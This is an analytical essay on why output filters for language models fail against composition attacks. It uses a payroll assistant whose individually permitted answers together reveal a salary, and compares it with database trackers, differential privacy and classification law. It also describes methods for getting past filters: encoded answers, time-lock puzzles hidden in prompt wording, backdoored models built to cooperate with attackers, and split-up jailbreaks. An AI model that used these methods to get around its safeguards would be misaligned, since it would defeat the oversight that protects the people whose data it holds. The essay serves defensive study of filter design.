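Doubling the list to 2,000 answers would multiply the number of sets of five by about 32. A thousand checks a second is also a high estimate if each check requires judging what five pieces of text reveal together.

The provider doesn't have to check all 8.25 trillion sets of five answers one by one. It can check all 1,000 answers together, because someone who has all of them can work out everything that someone with only five can. If the full list reveals nothing forbidden, no selection from it does either. For pay totals, a computer can do this check with ordinary algebra by treating each total as an equation and testing whether the equations together determine anyone's salary. It is much less clear how to do the same for answers in everyday language, because the possible ways of combining them are not known in advance.

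If the complete list fails the check, the provider must remove answers until it passes. It could instead limit each person to a few answers and check only sets of that size, but it would then have to check the large numbers of sets shown in the table. People could also get around the limit by pooling their answers, since five people with five answers each can have twenty-five in total.

Checking the approved templates can miss a leak that comes from what fills their blanks. The leak in the payroll case comes entirely from the blanks. "The five people in [group] earn [total] together" is one template, but a company with 50 employees has 2,118,760 different groups of five. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues wrote that a provider could check the approved templates exhaustively whatever the blanks contained, which may be true for dangers in the fixed wording. The 2024 version limits the blanks to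 permitted options too, but the provider then has to count every way of filling them as a separate answer.

Whoever does the checking must also decide what users already know, because a colleague may be able to infer a salary from totals when a stranger could not.

A very short list avoids most of these problems. Thirty fixed answers about opening hours and holiday dates form only 142,506 sets of five, and few of those would need review. But the company wouldn't need a language model to give thirty fixed answers, because they would fit on a single printed page.

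## How composition differs from encoding, undecidability and jailbreaks

Researchers give several other reasons why filters must fail, some of them in the same papers as the argument about composition. These reasons all concern single texts that a filter misjudges. The text may be a program that is too hard to analyse, an encoded answer, a request that takes more computing power to recognise than the filter has, or simply something the filter gets wrong. The arguments rest on different assumptions, and the failures have different remedies. None of the remedies stops a composition attack, because in that attack the filter judges each text correctly.

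### Programs that no filter can judge in general

Suppose the company forbids its payroll assistant to write any program that prints Ana's salary. For any program A, someone can ask for a new program that runs A without showing its output and then prints the salary. The new program breaks the rule if and only if A finishes. A filter that judged every program correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so no such filter exists.

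Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the point. Let L(M) be the set of inputs accepted by a Turing machine M, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and let 𝒫 be the collection of such sets that the provider permits. Unless 𝒫 covers every machine or none, no algorithm can decide, for every machine description ⟨M⟩, whether L(M) is in 𝒫. Glukhov and colleagues apply this to filters that judge programs by what they do. The permissible set P then contains a region that no algorithm can decide, so no algorithm can decide P as a whole.

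They summarise the result as showing that no algorithm can determine, for every text, whether it is permissible. That is correct, but only because some texts are programs, and a filter could still be right about every pay total and every email.

Real computers also have limited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states. If it returns to an earlier state without receiving new input, it will repeat itself forever, so in principle one could settle the question by running the program and waiting. In practice this is hopeless, since 300 bits already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Glukhov and colleagues cite computer virus detection as evidence that judging programs by their behaviour remains difficult.

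But Rice's theorem allows a filter that never passes a bad program, as long as the filter may refuse some good ones. A provider can therefore refuse any program it can't verify, for example by permitting only programs that never read the salary table. Glukhov and colleagues also grant that attackers may not reliably find the undecidable cases, so requiring a filter to verify everything may be too cautious.

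The three functions for ranking staff by pay are short programs that any programmer can check. Even a perfect check would not help the company, because each function is harmless on its own. Rice's theorem does not apply to a syntactic rule, which only looks for patterns in the text, but a composition attack can still get past such a rule.

### Answers in code

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a filter can't recognise a forbidden text once the model has encoded it. They presented this in 2023 as a theorem that, unlike Rice's, holds for texts of limited length. Let Σⁿ be the set of all strings of at most n tokens, and let g be a reversible transformation of these strings, such as a cipher that replaces each letter with another. The theorem has two assumptions:

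1. The model can apply any transformation g that the user describes.
2. If x is forbidden, then g(x) is also forbidden for a user who knows how to reverse g.

The second assumption, which they call the *invariance of semantic censorship*, is that a forbidden message is still forbidden when written in cipher. They conclude that if the filter can't determine which transformations the user knows, P must be either empty or equal to Σⁿ, so the provider has to forbid everything or allow everything.

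The proof is by contradiction. Suppose P contains some strings but not all. Choose a permissible string x and a forbidden string y. (Glukhov and colleagues use two sets of equal size, but one string from each is enough.) Let g swap x and y and leave every other string unchanged. This g is a *bijection*, meaning that it pairs each string with exactly one string, so the user can reverse it. When the model outputs x, its answer may have been x, or it may have been y with g applied. The user may know g, so by the second assumption x must count as forbidden, which contradicts the choice of x as permissible.

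For example, let x be "Good morning" and y be "Ana earns 62,000". A user could have arranged with the assistant that "Good morning" stands for the salary. A filter that reads only the words "Good morning" can't rule this out, so on these assumptions it must block the greeting, and every other harmless sentence for the same reason.

#### Where the information comes from

The second assumption is the weak point, because a user who may choose any g can make any string encode any other. The one-time pad has the same property, since 1101 can stand for any four-digit secret, depending on the key. Whether an encoded answer discloses anything therefore depends on how the user got the key.

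Suppose the employee writes a codebook that pairs each of the 90 possible round-thousand salaries with a different harmless sentence. He gives the codebook to the assistant, asks what Ana earns, and receives one of the sentences. He now knows her salary, about 6.5 bits of information. None of that information was in the codebook, which he wrote without knowing her salary.

Suppose a friend in the payroll department tells him that "Good morning" stands for 62,000. The assistant greets him as it greets everyone, and he decodes the greeting correctly. This time all the information came from the friend. The invariance assumption still makes the greeting forbidden, because the assumption depends only on whether the user can reverse g. The alphabet objection therefore applies here too, with the key in place of the structure.

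Under a more careful assumption, g(x) would be forbidden only if the user fixed g without knowing x. The theorem would then be much weaker. An output-only filter still couldn't certify that "Good morning" is harmless, because somebody might have written a codebook in which it stands for the salary. But the provider would no longer have to treat every greeting as a disclosure, and could consider how likely such a codebook is.

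The swap in the proof also depends on knowing which string the filter will pass. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that real attackers usually don't know this and have to pick a transformation that works whatever the answer is. An ordinary cipher does, but it tends to produce gibberish. A filter can refuse gibberish, though this would inconvenience people who need random-looking strings for legitimate reasons. A codebook of ordinary sentences avoids the gibberish, and the two-output attack is the smallest version of such a codebook.

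#### Reading the request as well

The model usually learns the transformation from the user's request, so a filter that reads the request together with the answer sees the transformation too. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to such filters, but they expect undecidability to remain a problem because the instructions for a transformation can be a program.

A filter that sees the user's instructions can't always read the answer. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. If a user asks for an answer encrypted this way, the filter could recognize the request and refuse it, even though it couldn't read the answer. If the model uses a separate tool to do the encryption, the provider can also check the text before it reaches the tool.

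An encoded answer gives its recipient the forbidden content in a single output, so a filter that had the key could block it. The same string can be part of an encoding attack or a composition attack. For example, the assistant might answer 1101, which is the secret 1011 encrypted with the one-time pad key 0110. If the employee chose the key himself, that one answer gives him the secret, so the attack is encoding. If he got the key from another permitted answer, the attack is composition, because neither answer alone reveals anything about the secret.

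### Filters with too little computing power

A filter may also fail to recognise a harmful request only because it has too little time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind from common cryptographic assumptions.

Their proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by a number n. For r = 2, n = 33 and t = 5, the steps are

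2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 31 → 4

The maker of the puzzle can take a shortcut because he knows that 33 = 3 × 11. Squaring 2 five times raises it to the power 2⁵ = 32. He can replace the exponent 32 with 12, its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Then 2¹² = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. If the primes are large and the puzzle requires a billion squarings, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the factors has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers working in parallel would not help much.

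The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits, which the attacker uses to choose the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. For instance, if there are four equally likely ways to ask for a pay total, the choice among them can carry two bits. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and it can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

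#### What the theorem covers

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there *exists* a model that the attacker can trigger in this way. The model they construct for the proof checks every prompt for hidden puzzles. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the theorem therefore does not show that an honestly trained model already in use is vulnerable.

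The theorem also requires a large gap in computing power between the model and the filter. If the model takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, for some unspecified ε below 1. If ε were one half and t were a billion, the limit would be about 32,000 steps. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing power would take 100 million steps and fall outside the theorem. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, which goes further than their proof. Filters much closer to the model in speed may well be unable to solve the underlying puzzle, but the theorem does not establish this.

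A provider could respond by giving the filter as much computing power as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald explain that Ball and colleagues leave this case aside because the provider could use a trustworthy filter that was as capable as the model in place of the model, and would have to solve the same problem again for an untrustworthy one. Ball and colleagues recommend access to the model's weights and internal workings, which they think government auditors should also have.

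They prove two further versions that hold even against filters with more computing power than the model, as long as the filters can't break the encryption. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and in the other the model has a public key. Both need a model deliberately built to cooperate with attackers. A related theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. It uses a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in text, as the signal that triggers the model. The signal reaches the model if the watermark survives every change the filter may make.

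All these constructions need prompts that can vary widely. A user choosing from a menu of 1,024 approved requests conveys only 10 bits per request, which is far too few to hide a puzzle. A composition attack can still work against such a menu.

#### Their result for output filters

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that see both the prompt and the answer and may have more computing power than the model. The difficulty comes from their definition of harm, which assumes a measure of an answer's long-term harmfulness that neither the model nor the filter has access to, and that may take far longer to compute than either can run. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The harm may go unnoticed until the company has carried out the plan.

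In the proof, a malicious model hides a time-lock puzzle in the wording of an otherwise ordinary answer. The model can create the puzzle quickly, but solving it would take too long for either the model or the filter. The harmfulness measure computes the puzzle's solution, which determines whether the answer counts as harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish such answers from ordinary ones.

This shows that harm *can* be too hard to detect in advance, but it is weak evidence that real harms are, because Ball and colleagues choose the measure to suit their construction. There, the model itself is the attacker, whereas in a composition attack the model may be entirely honest. The employee who subtracts one pay total from another also needs hardly any computing power.

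#### Changes between the versions

In the abstract of the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues concluded that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. In 2026 they removed this claim from the title and abstract and moved the discussion to an appendix, along with the theorems about shared and public keys. The new abstract also now states explicitly that the result about requests depends on a difference in computing power. But in both abstracts they conclude that external filters can't make a model safe, which is a stronger claim than that some models defeat such filters.

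The 2026 version adds experiments with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts and two small filter models, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 2 let through 34 per cent of the prompts in plain form and between 66 and 88 per cent when they came with an encoded version. ShieldGemma let through 79 per cent in plain form and between 78 and 92 per cent with encoding.

Ball and colleagues take the increase as support for their account of computing power. But the conversation they gave the filters in the encoded tests also contained the decoded prompt in plain words. The filters did not have to decode anything, so the extra failures look more like ordinary classification errors. Ball and colleagues also tried 60 of the encoded prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They show two cases where it answered the encoded prompt after refusing the plain one, but give no success rate.

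### Jailbreaks

The hidden puzzle is an unusually sophisticated jailbreak, since it makes the model give an answer that is itself forbidden. Most jailbreaks are much simpler. Wolf et al. (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, mention jailbreaks in which users get a model to play a malicious character. Glukhov and colleagues summarise the paper's theoretical result: if a model produces unwanted answers with any probability above zero, there are prompts that make such answers as likely as the attacker wishes. This seriously limits what training a model to refuse can achieve, but a perfect output filter would block the unwanted answer however likely it was.

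Some jailbreaks resemble composition attacks because they also divide something into pieces. An attacker may split a forbidden phrase within one prompt into fragments that a prompt filter doesn't flag. The model then joins the fragments and answers the forbidden question in a single output, which the output filter can check. In a composition attack, the pieces are the model's answers, and the attacker joins them after they have passed the output filter.

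In other jailbreaks, each request in a conversation goes slightly further than the last, toward a final answer that the rules forbid. They work because the model or the filter becomes more permissive as the conversation goes on. A filter that judged the final answer correctly, regardless of the build-up, would stop the attack. If each answer is permitted but together they disclose something forbidden, the attack is a composition attack within one conversation.

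The usual remedies for jailbreaks are better training and better classifiers. For example, Ball and colleagues report that researchers who got past a model's refusals by conversing in cipher recommended adding ciphers to its safety training. A better classifier would also have stopped some attacks that researchers describe as decomposition, because one of the pieces was itself forbidden and the filter missed it.

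The table compares the cases. A "perfect judge" assesses each output correctly, including what the recipient can decode from it, but has no record of any other output.

| Reason for failure | What the filter sees | Is any single output forbidden? | Would a perfect judge of single outputs help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | A program | Yes, if what the program does is forbidden | Yes, but no algorithm can judge every program |
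| Encoding | An answer in code | Yes, for a user who can decode it | Yes |
| Too little computing power to judge requests | A request that looks innocent | Yes, the answer to it | Yes |
| Too little computing power to judge answers | An answer that looks harmless | Yes | Yes, but no efficient filter can be one |
| Jailbreak | A disguised request, then the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Composition attack | One permissible part | No | No |

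## The same problem in databases, secrecy rules and copyright

Composition attacks are older than language models. Statisticians, secrecy officials and copyright researchers have all tried to protect something that a series of disclosures, each harmless on its own, could give away. They have tested several of the remedies a model provider might try.

### Forbidding questions about small groups

A *statistical database* holds records about individuals but gives out only counts, totals and other summaries. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing questions about very small groups is almost never enough to keep those records confidential, as many designers in the 1970s had believed it was.

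Their example is a fictional university college with twelve people on its payroll. The attacker wants to know Dodd's salary and knows that she is the only female computer science professor. A minimum group size does not protect her, because the attacker can ask for the total pay of all twelve people ($194,000) and of everyone except female computer science professors ($179,000), then subtract. So the system must refuse questions about very large groups too. A system with n records answers only if the group has between k and n − k members. If k is 2, the college's system answers questions about groups of two to ten.

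The attacker now asks for the total pay of the women, which is $90,000, and of the women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. These groups have five and four members, so the system answers both questions, and the difference is Dodd's salary of $15,000. Denning and colleagues call the second group a *tracker*. The attacker adds enough other people to a forbidden small group to make it permitted, then subtracts their total, much as the employee did with the payroll totals.

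That tracker works only for Dodd. A *general tracker* works for everyone in the database, and any group with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. The college's seven men are one example. The attacker first gets the total pay of the men ($104,000) and of the women ($90,000), which add up to $194,000 for the whole college. Then he asks for two padded totals:

Dodd and all the men: $119,000
Dodd and all the women: $90,000

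(The second total equals the women's total because Dodd is already one of them.) Together the two groups contain everybody once and Dodd twice, so

119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = 15,000

To find somebody else's salary, he puts that person in Dodd's place and uses the same men and women as padding.

Raising k helps little. If k is 4, the college's system answers only questions about groups of four to eight. But a user can still learn that the four mathematicians made political contributions of $900 in total and that the same four plus Dodd made $950, so Dodd gave $50. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size could make a database useless for statistics without making it secure.

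Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite a medical database in which ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knows ten characteristics of a patient can split those characteristics into two groups in at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and one of these splits will usually give a tracker. A general tracker is certain to exist if n is at least 4k and the people in the database fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. Greater variety among the people makes the statistics more useful and a tracker more likely to exist.

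The attacker still needs background knowledge. If he knows only that Dodd is a woman in the computer science department, two people fit the description, and he learns their combined pay of $18,000 without learning who earns what.

One remedy that Denning and colleagues list does stop the subtraction. The designers can divide the records into fixed blocks, such as departments, and answer questions only about whole blocks. Adding or subtracting the totals for whole departments can only produce figures for other combinations of whole departments, so the permissible set is closed under these operations. But then nobody can ask how the women's pay compares with the men's. The blocks also don't protect a person from colleagues who share what they know. The statistics department has three members, so any two of them can subtract their own salaries from the department's total to find the third.

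In *Secure Databases* (1979), published in the same journal issue, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton considered the access controls of the time unsuitable for this problem because such controls had "no notion of a history of information already given out". A stateless filter has the same limitation.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

The natural next step is to keep a history of earlier answers. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe an auditor that checks whether the answer to each new question, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal forbidden information, and refuses if it would. A stateful monitor for a language model would work in much the same way.

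In *Simulatable Auditing* (2005), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim pointed out that refusals can leak information too. Suppose three colleagues have received bonuses, and the auditor must keep each person's bonus secret. An attacker asks for the total and learns it is 1,500. He then asks for the largest bonus. If it is 700, the auditor can answer, because the attacker won't know who received it. If it is 500, all three must have received 500, so the auditor refuses. Because the auditor refuses only in that case, the attacker learns all three bonuses from the refusal.

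Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed that the auditor should decide whether to answer a new question without looking at the true answer, using only the questions and the answers it has already given. The attacker has these too, so he could predict a refusal himself and learns nothing new from one. In the example, the auditor would always refuse to state the largest bonus after giving the total, because 500 is one of the possible answers. The drawback is that it also refuses when the true answer would have done no harm.

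Totals are easier to audit than maxima. Whether a set of totals reveals somebody's pay normally depends on who is in each group, not on the amounts, so an auditor can decide whether to release the totals without looking at any salary. It is harder to make a language model's output filter decide without seeing the answer, because the filter has to read the output. If an assistant may tell staff that a project is on schedule but not that it is late, staff can infer from a refusal that it is late. US government agencies avoid this problem by refusing to confirm or deny that certain records exist, whether or not they do.

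### Approximate answers

If exact totals are dangerous, the database could give approximate ones. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how inaccurate the answers must be to protect privacy. In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, so the database is a string d₁, ..., dₙ of zeros and ones. A question selects a group of people, and the true answer is the number of ones in that group. The system may change each answer by up to E.

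Suppose an attacker asks for the count in every possible group, and each answer is within E of the true count. He then searches for any string c whose counts are all within E of the answers. At least one such string exists, because the true one fits. Some people may have a true bit of 1 but a bit of 0 in c. The true count for this group is its full size, and the count in c is zero. Both counts are within E of the system's answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning applies to the people whose true bit is 0 and whose bit in c is 1, so c is wrong for at most 4E people in total. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 of the secret bits right.

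This attacker would have to ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, which is impossible. Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack that works when the errors are well below the square root of n. The attacker asks about randomly chosen groups, and the number of questions grows only a little faster than n. For a database of 10,000 people, the square root is 100. Errors much smaller than that would hardly be noticeable in a count of several thousand, and they would not protect the people in the database.

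*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* cites Dwork and Roth's textbook for the general rule that a database can't keep its records private if it answers too many questions too precisely. Larger errors and fewer questions both help. A language model's occasional mistakes therefore offer little protection against someone who can ask many overlapping questions.

### Publishers who don't know about each other

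All these defences assume that one system answers every question. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) studies what happens when several organisations publish anonymised data independently. It uses "composition attack" to mean an attack that combines these releases.

A simple version works by finding what two groups have in common. Suppose two clinics publish records without names, and each replaces exact ages and addresses with ranges, so that every patient shares a description with at least three others. Someone knows that Ana attended both clinics for the same complaint. In the first clinic's records, the four patients who fit her description have hay fever, asthma, eczema and migraine. In the second's, they have migraine, back pain, anaemia and insomnia. Only migraine appears in both lists, so Ana's complaint is migraine.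 Each clinic hid her among four people, and neither could have prevented the inference without knowing what the other would publish.

In their experiments, Ganta and colleagues found that even a simple attack of this kind could breach privacy under a large class of the anonymisation techniques then available. They also explained that some existing attempts to allow for an attacker's background knowledge had missed the problem because they covered only certain kinds of knowledge, which didn't include another organisation's release.

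Ideally, a privacy guarantee would hold whatever the attacker already knows, but no useful database can guarantee that nobody will learn anything about a person from it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved a general result of this kind in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. For example, suppose somebody knows that Ana earns exactly 2,000 less than the average designer. If a statistics office publishes the average, this person learns her salary, even if Ana never took part in the survey. Dwork and Naor therefore argue for the more modest aim of limiting the difference that Ana's own record makes.

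### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* makes this aim precise. Let M be a procedure that uses random numbers to produce an answer from a database. M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set R of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R]

The smaller ε is, the less the answer can depend on any one person. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing Ana's record can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5 per cent of its previous value. Suppose the record is a single yes or no. A procedure that reports the truth 52.5 per cent of the time and the opposite 47.5 per cent of the time meets this standard, because 52.5 / 47.5 is about 1.105. An attacker who thought yes and no were equally likely would be at most 52.5 per cent sure after seeing the report.

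The definition has a simple *composition rule*. If k releases are each ε-differentially private, and each uses fresh random numbers, then all of them together are kε-differentially private. The probability of seeing a particular series of answers is the product of their separate probabilities, so the ratios multiply:

e^ε × e^ε × ... × e^ε = e^(kε)

For 20 releases at ε = 0.1, the total ε is at most 20 × 0.1 = 2. Since e² is about 7.4, an attacker who starts with odds of 1 : 1 can reach at most 7.4 : 1, or 88 per cent certainty.

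The 88 per cent figure is a worst case, which he reaches with the yes-or-no procedure only if all 20 reports agree. That happens about three times in a million. If he goes by the majority of the reports, he will be right about 59 per cent of the time.

The rule doesn't require the publishers to cooperate. If 20 clinics each make one release at 0.1, the same limit applies to someone who collects all of them. Ganta and colleagues emphasise that definitions of this type provably resist composition attacks, even when the attacker has arbitrary outside information. "Resist" here means that the loss of privacy still adds up, but in a known way. At 100 releases the total is 10, and the limit on the odds is about 22,000 to 1, which gives almost no protection.

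An output filter has no equivalent of this sum, because it decides whether an answer is permissible without measuring how much the answer reveals. Two permissible answers may together reveal nothing, or they may reveal a salary, and the provider can't tell which by counting them. If each answer had an upper bound on how much it contributed, the provider could keep a running total and stop at a chosen limit. Researchers have since proposed bounds of this kind for language models.

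A provider using such a budget has to decide whose answers to add together. If it keeps a separate total for each account, people can pool their answers and exceed the limit. If it keeps one total for everybody, the database must stop answering for good once the budget is used up. With a budget of 2, that happens after 20 questions at 0.1 each.

Differential privacy also makes answers less accurate. A standard way to make a total differentially private is to add random noise whose average size is the largest possible effect of one record, divided by ε. If nobody in Dodd's college can earn more than $25,000, the average error at ε = 0.1 is $250,000, which is more than the college's payroll. In a database of a million people with the same maximum salary, the same error would change the average salary by 25 cents. Differential privacy is therefore much better suited to statistics about large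 populations than to a manager's questions about a team of five.

### Secret compilations

Database designers at least know what they are protecting, but officials who handle government secrets have to apply a similar idea to documents of every kind. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classified information in the United States. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

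The order still applies. The Trump and Biden administrations retained it, according to a Department of Justice guide to freedom-of-information law. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, named it as the source of the current rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The rule on compilations predates the order. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the same wording from an earlier order when it reported that the US Navy had told its officials to consider classification by compilation because of the large volume of data on its systems.

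The second condition in section 1.7(e) is close to a definition of compositional leakage. Officials must also identify what the combination reveals beyond its parts, so they can't classify a collection of documents merely because it is large. As with any other secret, they must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

By 1982, an appeals court had held that the government could withhold a sensitive compilation even if its component parts were not necessarily classified. The case, *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, concerned a request for the Army's ratings of its major combat units. The Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1982) reports that the appeals court reversed a lower court's order to release the ratings.

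The rule works best when the government holds the only copies of the items. If they are already public, anyone can compile them, and classifying the official compilation only prevents officials from sharing it. To protect the combined fact, the government would have to withhold at least one of the items as well. A provider can likewise forbid one part of a composition attack, but people who have an innocent use for that part would object.

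### The mosaic theory

The *mosaic theory* extends the argument to information that the government doesn't hold. It matters in cases under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. Exemption 1 of the Act lets agencies withhold properly classified information.

Department of Justice training slides use the example of a log to distinguish the theory from classification by compilation. The log lists dates next to tracking numbers that contain geographic abbreviations. No single number is classified, and the log as a whole doesn't reveal a secret. But a reader might combine the places and dates with information that is already public and complete a classified picture. In that case, according to the slides, the agency may classify the log and withhold it.

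The government bases this on its own experience. According to a WNYC Studios radio report, the United States works out the plans of potential adversaries from scattered pieces of open information, and officials assume that adversaries can do the same. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) considers the theory uncontroversial as a description of how seemingly insignificant information may become significant in combination, but he is concerned that people usually present it as an argument for a particular decision.

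The mosaic theory is very hard to refute. David Pozen criticised it in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article, written while he was a law student. According to WNYC Studios' summary of his view, the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse. Charles Davis, a freedom-of-information specialist, told Defense Media Network that the theory is so ambiguous that the government can use it to justify withholding whatever it considers dangerous.

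The one-time pad shows why this criticism is a strong one. For any string of digits, there is a second string that turns it into a given secret. Similarly, one can imagine a missing piece of information that would make almost any document revealing. If an agency only has to say that such a piece might exist, it can withhold almost anything. The claim becomes meaningful when the agency identifies the piece, or at least the kind of piece, and gives some reason to think an adversary has it. Often the agency can't do this in public without giving away the secret.

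Judges are not well placed to check an agency's prediction that disclosure would cause harm. According to the Department of Justice guide, courts accept that such predictions will always be speculative to some extent, and ask only whether they are reasonable. In a 2017 case brought by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a court allowed the government to withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The court accepted as reasonable the government's explanation that the printouts could reveal national security information that was "not evident from looking at the documents in isolation".

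Just Security reports that the government has also used the theory more often in freedom-of-information cases since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The danger could have grown, or the government could be more tempted to invoke the theory, and the number of cases alone doesn't show which. A provider that refused harmless requests because they might be part of an unknown plan would find it just as hard to justify the refusals to its users.

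### Copyright

Copyright law protects the expression in a particular work, so the protected material is also fairly well defined. To prove infringement, a copyright owner must generally show that the copier had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Vyas, Kakade and Barak turned the first requirement into a mathematical condition on a model, called *near access-freeness*.

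They compare the model p with a second model r that has never had access to the copyrighted work c. In the strictest version of the condition, p is kₓ-near access-free on a prompt x if, for every such work c and every possible answer y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^(kₓ) × r(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that p gives the answer y to the prompt x. If r would reproduce a long passage of c by coincidence with probability one in 10⁶⁰, and kₓ is 10, then p may reproduce it with probability at most about one in 10⁵⁷. A single such prompt is therefore extremely unlikely to produce the passage.

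Vyas and colleagues show how to meet this condition in practice. They divide the training data into two separate parts, train one model on each, and combine the two. In one version, the combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for every possible answer, then scales the results up so that they add up to 1. If a poem is in only one part, one model may recite it half the time, but the other will almost never produce it, so the combined model is very unlikely to recite it. In experiments with text and image models, they found no significant loss of quality. The method depends on keeping all copies of a work in the same part, which is difficult for a poem that thousands of websites quote.

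Since the condition applies to one prompt at a time, it is open to composition. Suppose a user wants a poem from the training data and asks yes-or-no questions about each letter in turn. A model that has never seen the poem will be right about half the time if it has to guess. With kₓ = 1, the limit for p is

2¹ × ½ = 1

so p may answer correctly every time, and enough such answers would spell out the poem. This does not show that a real near access-free model would give these answers, only that the condition would allow it to. One could add up the values of kₓ, as in differential privacy, but the definition sets no limit on their sum.

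*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), by Aloni Cohen, proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. Cohen accepts that the condition protects against a single prompt that is independent of the training data. It gives no guarantee against many prompts, a point Cohen credits to earlier work, or against a single prompt derived from the ideas in a work. Copyright does not protect ideas, so a user may legitimately base a prompt on them. The bound is also only relative, so if the prompt makes r likely to produce the protected text, p may be likely to produce it too.

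Cohen proposes judging the user's whole course of action instead of a single answer, by comparing it with what would happen in a *clean room*, an imagined setting where the model has never trained on the copyrighted work. A user whose way of working would rarely lead to copying in the clean room should also rarely copy with the real model. Someone who types in a poem and asks for it back would copy it even in the clean room, so that copying doesn't count against the model. Cohen also proves that differentially private training provides this protection, as long as no copyrighted work influences more than one item in the training data.

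### A secret without a boundary

A payroll assistant is a statistical database with a language model in front of it, so the attacks on databases also apply to it. An attacker can use trackers or learn from refusals if the assistant answers consistently and lets him choose which groups to ask about. If anything, asking in ordinary language makes this easier.

The guarantees are harder to transfer, because each depends on a precise description of what needs protection. Dodd's salary is one entry in a table, and every permitted question is a formula that selects rows from that table. Differential privacy compares two databases that differ in one record, and near access-freeness compares a model with another that was not trained on a particular work. Removing a record or a work is a well-defined operation, even if it takes a lot of computation.

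A provider that wants to keep a model from teaching a forbidden skill has no such record to remove. The model may have learned the skill from thousands of documents, most of them harmless, and could still piece it together if any one of them were missing. There is also no fixed list of questions. In these respects the provider is more like the official who must decide whether a log would reveal a secret when combined with what someone already knows.

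People may not even agree on where the forbidden knowledge begins. Suppose a company tells its assistant not to disclose the company's strategy, but lets it discuss office leases, job advertisements and supplier contracts. A patient reader of its answers will eventually understand the strategy, but two directors reading the same answers could disagree about when that happened. Ana's salary doesn't raise this problem, because a reader either can or can't work out the number. A provider can partly address the problem by listing specific questions that nobody should be able to answer with the assistant's help, then measuring whether people can answer them.

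## Measuring what a collection of answers gives away

A provider that has listed the questions nobody should be able to answer still needs to measure how far its assistant has helped someone towards an answer. Glukhov and colleagues proposed such a measure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, which they circulated in October 2024 and presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Like the database researchers, they compare an attacker's beliefs before and after receiving the answers, and ask the provider to limit the difference.

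### Two kinds of attacker

A *security adversary*, in their terms, wants the model to produce a forbidden text. Each request q has a set T_q of forbidden outputs, and the attacker's score for getting the answer a is

s(q, a) = 1 if a is in T_q, and 0 otherwise

The model is secure if no request scores 1. Someone who uses a jailbreak is a security adversary, and researchers usually test a jailbreak by counting how often it produces a forbidden output.

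An *inferential adversary* wants the answer to a forbidden question. He starts with some belief about it, collects k answers to other questions, and succeeds to the extent that they give him good reason to believe a forbidden answer. None of the k answers has to be in T_q.

An attack can succeed by one standard and fail by the other. The employee who subtracts one payroll total from another scores 0 as a security adversary, although he learns exactly what Ana earns. A second employee who tricks the assistant into stating her salary scores 1, even if he learns nothing about it because the assistant has no access to the figure and invents 70,000.

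### Weighing a change in belief

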